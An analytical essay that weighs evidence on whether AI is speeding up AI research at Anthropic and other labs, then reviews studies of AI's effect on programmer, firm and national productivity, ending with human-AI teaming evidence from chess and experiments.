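METR's overall judgement of a speedup of about 2x also rests on the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most, but not all, of the team agreed with it, and METR said that 1.3x or 3x wouldn't have surprised it. The judgement covers only "well-specified tasks". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes these as tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic could be getting better at them twice as fast without improving at the same rate on messier work.

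Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, and was ordinary before and after. The newer unreleased models make a lasting change more likely. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found the result surprising. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

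### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work had been rising for months. In April it said that AI was well short of doubling its overall rate of progress, and that AI helped mostly with engineering rather than research judgement. In its public risk report in August, it described a speed-up that was significant but still less than twofold.

A private version of the August report was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

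Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two, so it matters whether the number is just above or just below that. According to Cotra, Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason for the speedup. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

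METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had also disagreed with Anthropic in May, when it judged that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

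### Is AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it calls this guess substantially uncertain.

It confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that Anthropic's training compute had started growing faster. In its view, other factors probably played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025, but AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff had no consensus. Brinsa mentions a researcher who said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

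The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that began that year. In 2024, OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with this, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed a very similar change, but not until late 2025.

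Each company sped up only once, by about a factor of two. If AI had doubled the pace on top of the gain from reasoning, the leading models would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, rather than twice as fast. So Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It also predicts that Anthropic's progress should now continue in a straight line at its new speed, as OpenAI's did. If AI is increasingly speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper. METR's reasons for thinking that AI is responsible for today's pace are redacted, so outsiders can't yet compare the two explanations properly.

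A change of leader can also make a whole industry seem to speed up. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic had become a larger part of it.

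### From a doubling to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works out how much faster in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Both add to effective compute, but researchers mainly improve the algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of all progress, or one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while training compute still supplies one, algorithms have to supply three, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of progress, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how large the speed-up is and how much of it comes from AI.

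The second step converts the speedup in algorithmic progress into an increase in labour. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so making them faster only partly speeds up their results. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour and experiments equal weight. Under that assumption, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup.

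The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that at the old pace, each year's improvements took 50% more work than the last, and Anthropic kept up by hiring 50% more people. At twice the pace, the work needed grows 2.25-fold in a year. Hiring still covers only a 50% increase, so the uplift from AI would also have to grow by 50% over the year, from 6.5 to almost 10, to keep progress from slowing.

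Cotra's final estimate is a speedup of about 10 times, though substantially more or less is plausible. This means each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. Having ten times as many researchers would help much less, because they would get in one another's way. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

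The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table below repeats the first two steps for different speed-ups, assuming that AI causes 80% of each speed-up and that algorithms used to supply half of all progress.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up from AI | Algorithms improve faster by | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
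| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

All of these speed-ups are within the range METR considers unsurprising, but they give uplifts that differ by a factor of eight. The uplift also depends on the weight given to experiments. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated, the 6.8 in the third row becomes about 18.

In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped up their work about 12-fold on average, close to Cotra's estimate of 10. METR gave the polls little weight. The question was about each person's own work, and someone can do today's tasks 12 times faster even if many of those tasks weren't worth doing before. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. They had less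 experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have, and the models were much weaker, but the trial is still a good reason not to treat the polls as confirmation of Cotra's estimate.

### More computers for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI raised the researchers' output while the compute for their experiments followed its previous trend. Tadepalli (2026) thinks that is unlikely in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute.

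He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, with labour accounting for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. METR's confident finding about training compute doesn't settle which of these cases applies, because compute for experiments could have grown faster even if training compute didn't.

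According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli divides METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, leaving the other 20% unexplained. The summary also quotes an Anthropic researcher who told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

This would greatly reduce the uplift that Cotra infers. In the third row of the table above, algorithms improve 2.6 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, that speedup requires an uplift of about 5.7 if research compute stays on its old path, but only 2.6 if research compute rises by the same factor as labour.

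There is no public figure for Anthropic's research compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That growth is enough to pay for more experiments, but the estimate doesn't show how much of the money went to research, and only growth above the earlier trend in spending could explain a speed-up.

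Tadepalli's argument is weaker if extra compute gets more expensive as a company uses more of it. Anthropic has to buy chips or take them from training and customers. By his figures, though, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute use to bring AI's share back up to 80%. Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its compute. But METR's figure would be right only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be shocked if a leading laboratory gave so little attention to its most important resource.

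METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. In Tadepalli's model, the company buys the extra compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. Without AI, neither the labour nor the compute would have risen, so AI would have caused all of that speed-up. This matters for policy because, if Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would remove much of the speed-up even if the AI kept getting better.

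METR found no bottleneck, including a shortage of compute for experiments, that seemed likely to slow Anthropic's progress over the next year. Tadepalli accepts this, but thinks it is true only because Anthropic can keep adding compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they allocate their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. If Anthropic published its own compute allocation going back to 2024, the dispute would be much easier to settle, because the data would show whether research compute grew faster after October 2025.

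### Eight times as much code

Another estimate of uplift uses code output at Anthropic, where staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) tries to estimate the real gain, but this is the personal opinion of one METR researcher, and some colleagues disagree with it.

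Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, the uplift is then the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Surprisingly, the answer barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for the rest of the work:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
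| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, extra code isn't much use without more of everything else, so researchers move time from coding to other work. AI must then make them enormously faster at coding for them to produce eight times as much code in the few hours they still spend on it. In the last row, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers spend most of their time coding, and AI needs to make them only about five times faster for them to produce the same amount of code.

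The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code. Kwa's central guess is 2.5.

The biggest uncertainty is whether a line of code is still as useful as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers who could use AI wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the trial had so few programmers that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If the same is true at Anthropic, eight times as many lines is equivalent to about 4.4 times as many lines written without AI, and the uplift is about two. Researchers also use AI to write things they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for monitoring an experiment. Kwa has seen this often at METR. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains after correcting for that is of little use, the uplift drops to 1.6.

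Kwa doesn't think longer code can explain most of the increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to eight times, even though the newer models don't seem to write much wordier code than earlier ones.

Kwa's 2.5 and Cotra's 10 are estimates of the same uplift, made a few months apart from different evidence. If AI still helped only with code, a tenfold uplift would require 100 times as much code. With only eight times as much code, a tenfold uplift would require researchers to do 12.5 times as much of their other work, including thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. Some of the difference between the estimates may reflect real progress since the spring. Kwa also expects AI to help with more than code, and a staff survey in March gave a median uplift of four. But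 it is hard to believe that thinking and meetings have become more than ten times as productive. The lower estimates seem more likely, either because research compute accounts for part of the speedup or because overall progress hasn't quite doubled.

### A steady line at Google

Google DeepMind examined its own progress in October 2026 and found no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still steered or contributed to about 88% of code changes.

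A month later, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

The two statements can both be true. Research gets harder, so a laboratory without help from AI may slow down. Suppose progress would have fallen to 70% of its old pace, but AI makes the laboratory 1.43 times as fast. Progress then continues at its old pace, and the index shows a straight line. AI would be a major reason for the laboratory's gains, even though progress was no faster than before. Checking whether this happened would require Google to report how much its staff and research compute had grown.

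Google and Anthropic may also differ less than they seem to. They use different indexes, and Anthropic's speed-up shrinks from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds other developers' models to the analysis. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, a lab that adopted them at a different time would have its jump in a different year, or spread over several years.

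But one laboratory could really be gaining more from AI than the other. AI writes most of the code at both, so that alone can't explain why one has doubled its pace and the other hasn't. A laboratory benefits more if it also has spare compute for the extra experiments and lets AI run them with little supervision. Anthropic's evidence therefore shows what may be possible at a laboratory that uses AI heavily, but it doesn't show that the whole industry has doubled its speed.

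### The researchers' shrinking share

AI researchers probably get more help from AI than any other workers. They have models nobody else can use, colleagues who built those models, and far more computing power than other people. Even Kwa's estimate means they do in two days what used to take a week.

Most of that gain comes from AI working with people. AI had come to do 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. If people had done the other 74% at their old speed, the total would have risen by only about a third. That is less than even Kwa's uplift, so AI must also be making people much faster at the work they still lead.

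In October 2026, Anthropic's researchers using AI could still do much more than AI could alone. Chan and Huamani report METR's finding that AI still needs people's help to make major contributions to the core of model training.

People's lead may not last, because AI's share rose from 1% to 26% in five months. People's share can shrink even as they produce more. If researchers triple their output and AI produces the same amount, the researchers' share falls to half. But Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that AI could soon make important contributions autonomously.

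The work that people still lead increasingly involves judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, reports tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The tests added tasks that take people far longer than METR's earlier ones, and more tasks without a clear right answer.

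Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding. In one test, METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, welcomed the more open-ended tests and wasn't surprised by the results.

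AI learns most easily from work that a computer can check, so it is taking over the checkable parts of research first. That leaves researchers with the parts where even they can't be sure how well they are doing.

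## How much of AI's gain reaches finished work, firms and the economy

Like AI researchers, the open-source programmers in METR's early-2025 trial found it hard to tell how well they were working, and they wrongly thought AI had made them faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

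The programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. Before they started, they expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

The study had so few participants that the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, and the tools it tested are now well over a year old.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the original programmers' time by 18% and the new ones' by 4%, but both results are consistent with no effect. For the original group, the range runs from 38% less time to 9% more.

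METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they held back the tasks that AI would help with most, in case they had to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber.

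A trial can miss a large gain from AI if participants hold back a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand but only two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44. If the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial will show no time saved.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and that its own estimates are too low. That seems right, but the refusals are weaker evidence than they look, because they show that programmers expected AI to help a lot, and the programmers in the first trial had expected that too.

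### Twice as many changes at one company

Timing single tasks also misses what a firm learns over months of use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within a year with AI. The company would measure productivity by how many pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer got into its software per month. It did not limit developers' spending on AI tools.

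The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers proposed an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

He and colleagues estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracting the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. They found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026. It might also have come from AI, for example through better models or AI reviewers, but the data can't show whether it did. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically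 significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods miss gains that grow as people use AI more.

The gain was also uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. This may be partly because productive developers use AI more. Developers gained 44% on code the company had started since 2022 but only about 12% on older code, and the 12% could be due to chance. This helps explain METR's first result, since the programmers in that study all worked on mature projects.

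Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, didn't become more common as a share of all changes. That is reassuring, but people only revert a change when they notice a problem with it, so the revert rate doesn't measure bugs that nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain.

Human review changed much more. The number of changes proposed at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

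Together, those figures mean that the number of changes no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that got a written comment rose about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers. The amount of careful human review therefore grew mainly because the company had more reviewers. The company reached its target because it stopped requiring a person to look at every change.

### From code to software that people use

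A change to a program is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain beyond this stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is finished. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier.

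Developers who had adopted all three produced more of everything, but the increase got smaller as the work got closer to a finished product:

| What developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

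The gain shrinks most between lines of code and commits. Each commit now contains about six times as many lines as before, probably because writing long code with AI takes almost no effort and developers save it in bigger batches. Some of the extra lines do useful work that nobody had time for before, but the value of each commit is very unlikely to have risen sixfold.

Little of the gain is lost between commits and pull requests, since an agent working alone can prepare the whole pull request. Much more is lost before release, because somebody still has to read the changes, test how they work together and decide whether users should get them. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort at the next stage, so the two are strong complements. If they had equal weight, unlimited code with no extra human effort would raise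 the next stage's output by only 26%. Pull requests rose far more than that because agents now also do part of the later stages.

The number of releases may also understate the gain. A team that releases monthly makes twelve releases a year, however much it puts into each one. The figures above imply nearly twice as many pull requests per release, so users may be getting more improvements each time. Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure software quality directly.

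New apps have become more common since mid-2025, especially in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces studied, and a growing share of new apps fails to reach even a modest audience.

The extra apps may not be very good, or people may take a long time to find the good ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which from their data. A third possibility is that people have limited time for apps, so a better app mostly takes users from others. People would then benefit even though total use stayed flat, but Demirer and colleagues looked for evidence that people were finding apps that suited them better and found little. Their data also leave out software that firms write for their own use, which might be where a company like the one He and colleagues studied gets most of its benefit from AI.

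### How many firms use AI, and how much

Software is the most advanced use of AI so far, and most firms are far behind. Every two weeks, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* collects the results. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% in the period ending 1 November.

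The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its survey question about AI use twice, which makes longer comparisons harder. Until November 2025, it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services, and then it began asking about any business function (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025, while about 30% said yes to the new one by February 2026. In October 2026, an executive order made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which seems to have made little difference to the answers.

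Large firms are the most likely to use AI, with 40.7% using it on average over the six surveys to early October. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in May about 40% of firms in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI, compared with about 14% in retail.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares three of them, and the table adds the newest Census figure and one that weights firms by how many people they employ:

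| What the survey counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers who used it at work every day in the past week | November 2025 | 12% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |

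Sampling explains part of the difference between the surveys, and Allen thinks it explains most of it, since most firms are tiny but most people work for large ones. But in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weighting the Census result at that time by employment raised it only from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. The rest of the gap probably reflects what people count as using AI. An executive might count a single team's chatbot subscription, while someone answering the Census survey might not think it worth mentioning. Spending data also give a higher figure than the Census survey. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI by September, using data from Ramp, which handles business payments and whose customers may not be typical.

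Productivity depends more on how much firms use AI than on how many firms use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that most firms limit AI to three or fewer of their workers' tasks. About two-thirds use it to help people with tasks, and only 2% have cut jobs because of it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms use AI, but that executives use it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what an executive got done in those hours, the executive would get about 4% more done in a 40-hour week.

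Nine in ten of those executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Another survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found gains in labour productivity that varied by industry. Executives may not know their firm's gain any better than METR's programmers knew theirs, so neither survey is strong evidence of how large the gains are.

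### Output per hour

National statistics measure productivity without relying on people's impressions of AI. Output per hour in American business outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. The bureau's first estimate for the year, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was slightly lower.

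The past year's productivity growth of 2.4% was close to the averages of 2.2% a year since 1947 and 2.3% a year since late 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. It was nearly a percentage point higher than the average of 1.5% a year between late 2007 and late 2019.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, using data up to about June. They judge that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far, and that the recent pickup probably comes from trends that began before generative AI spread.

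Some evidence suggests a larger effect. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since generative AI arrived, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy as a whole. Firms in this sector use AI most, so a gain should appear there first. But Carollo and colleagues point out that the companies that make AI have become a noticeable part of the software industry. Some of the sector's growth may therefore come from selling AI to customers who haven't yet got much out of it.

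The national figures rule out a huge gain across the economy, but a modest gain would be very hard to distinguish from none. If the 12% of workers who use AI every day became 10% more productive and nobody else gained anything, output per hour would rise by 1.2%, or 0.4 percentage points a year over three years. By comparison, the bureau's latest revision changed the third quarter's annual growth rate by 1.3 points.

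### Electric motors and the J-curve

Useful technologies have failed to show up in productivity figures before. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electricity to try to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't supply half until about 1920.

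In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to each machine. Machines had to stand near a shaft, so factories were often several storeys high, and the shafts kept turning even if only one machine was in use. The first owners to buy electric motors often kept the shafts and just replaced the steam engine, which saved some fuel.

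The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this meant building a new factory, which made little sense while the old one still worked. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design such factories. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the growing use of these motors.

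A firm that has AI write code but changes nothing else is much like the owner who kept the shafts. The company He and colleagues studied went further by rebuilding its review process around AI. AI should spread faster than electric motors did, though, because firms can change software and procedures without waiting for a building to wear out, and AI can help make those changes. The comparison also starts from a technology we already know succeeded, while many others spread slowly and never produced a boom.

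Measurement adds another delay. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson point out that firms adopting a new technology spend a lot on training and reorganising work, but official statistics mostly don't count the results as output.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a day, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units a day for the same hours, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The next year all 100 workers make units again, 20% faster than before, and output reaches 120. Measured productivity rises by a third that year, although the new way of working is only 20% better. On a graph, productivity dips and then rises steeply, roughly in the shape of a J.

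### Little benefit or late benefit?

If AI's benefits are only delayed, as the J-curve suggests, gains should appear first where people use AI heavily and have changed how they work. Researchers can test this prediction. Without such a test, the J-curve can become an excuse, because anyone can say that a missing gain is still on its way.

In programming, that is mostly what has happened. At the company studied by He and colleagues, heavy users gained much more than light users, and developers gained more in newer code than in old code. In Demirer and colleagues' data, autocomplete raised releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%. Part of that increase came from better tools rather than from people learning to use AI, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that AI adds little to finished software.

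The best evidence for the more sceptical view is that people don't use more apps. Slow reorganisation within firms can't explain this, because the new apps had already reached the market. If much of the new software appeals to few people, some of the gain in code is worth very little, rather than merely delayed.

Outside programming, the J-curve can't be masking a large gain yet, because most firms haven't made the investment that would cause the dip. A firm that uses AI for three tasks, and whose executives spend 1.5 hours a week on it, isn't giving up much output to reorganise. Many such firms haven't started on the J-curve, so a benefit could still come, but later than if they were already in the dip. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, similarly expects no effect in the figures until companies move from cutting costs with AI to building new things with it.

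Even firms don't expect large gains soon. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, the same as Cowen's guess for economic growth. They could easily be wrong, especially if AI improves as fast as its developers expect, but their forecast shows that few of them are planning for a transformation.

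### How long the lag is

For a single programmer, the lag seems to be a few months at most. At He and colleagues' company, developers' average gain was already 1.32 times after three months of using AI and 1.41 times after nine. After that, their gains depended more on how much they used AI than on how long they had had it.

Firms take longer to gain from AI. Even in close to ideal conditions, the company needed ten months to double one measure of output, and by then its engineers had still gained little when working on older code. If AI's value doubles every four months and people's judgement doubles what they get from it, a firm ten months behind would produce only about a third as much as the newest AI working alone.

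Most American businesses don't use AI yet. At the pace of the past year, half would be using it by late 2029. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle, and in that case half would be using it around the end of 2028. Either date is at least six years after ChatGPT came out. Large firms could reach half by the middle of 2027, and firms with at least 250 employees employ more than half of American workers. But the Census Bureau counts a firm as using AI even if it has changed nothing else, so firms must take longer to get most of the benefit than these dates suggest.

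The lag might shrink once a company has adopted AI for the first time. A company that has already moved its code review to AI may be able to switch to the next model in a day, so most of those ten months would not be repeated. He and his colleagues checked whether AI users pulled further ahead of coworkers who didn't use it after each of three new model releases, and found no clear sign that they did. By the last release, though, only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few to show whether the new model had helped.

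## Whether people still add to what AI does alone

A firm whose staff had every new model on the day of its release could still fall behind, because they would keep pace only if they did better with the model than the model did alone. Most productivity studies don't make this comparison, but chess players have been making it for more than twenty years.

### Amateurs with three computers

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion. The next year Kasparov played another leading grandmaster, Veselin Topalov, in a match where each player could use a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had won 4–0 in rapid games without computers. With computers they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

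In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Several grandmasters entered with powerful machines, but Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs with three computers, won. They were much weaker players than their opponents, but they were better at using the programs, especially at deciding which positions the computers should search deeply. Garry Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method could beat a strong computer, and even strong players who used computers badly.

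People could add this much because chess programs still had weaknesses, such as missing plans that took too many moves to work. As the programs improved, there was less for people to correct. The best programs are now rated more than 700 points above the best human players. The two rating lists aren't exactly comparable, but if they were, a top grandmaster would score less than 2% against such a program. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use any program, nearly all top-level games are drawn. The human advantage lasted perhaps a decade, but its end is hard to date because there were few large freestyle tournaments after 2008.

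Chess probably makes people's prospects look worse than they are in other work. Its rules never change and everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so nobody has to choose a goal. There is also a limit to how well it can be played, and two players near that limit will usually draw even if one knows something the other doesn't. Research has no such limit, so people may be able to add to what AI does for longer.

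### Who is better alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together on many tasks. The experiments dated from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI, whichever did better alone.

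The average combines two kinds of experiment with very different results. When people alone were better than the AI, the two together did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. The type of task also mattered. Teams lost 0.27 when choosing among fixed options and gained 0.19 when creating something, such as a text or an image, though only 34 of the results concerned creation and the gain could be due to chance.

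These experiments are now history, because nearly all of them used AI much weaker than today's. But the pattern should still hold if it comes from how people decide when to trust AI, and one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe suggests that it does. Cabrera and colleagues gave people the same kind of help from an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
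|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| People with AI | 69% | 90% |

With the reviews, people were poor at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI. A rough calculation assumes that people and the AI made their mistakes independently, and that the final answer was always one of their two answers. On those assumptions, exactly one of them was right about 48% of the time. People picked the right answer in about 60% of those cases, but would have picked it in 69% by always siding with the AI. With the birds, people who could identify them could also tell when they were likely to be wrong. They picked the right answer in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

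### Why a better AI is harder to help

A person who reviews an AI's answers can correct its mistakes, but can also overrule answers that were right. As the AI improves, there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose a reviewer correctly fixes half of the AI's wrong answers and wrongly overrules 5% of its right ones:

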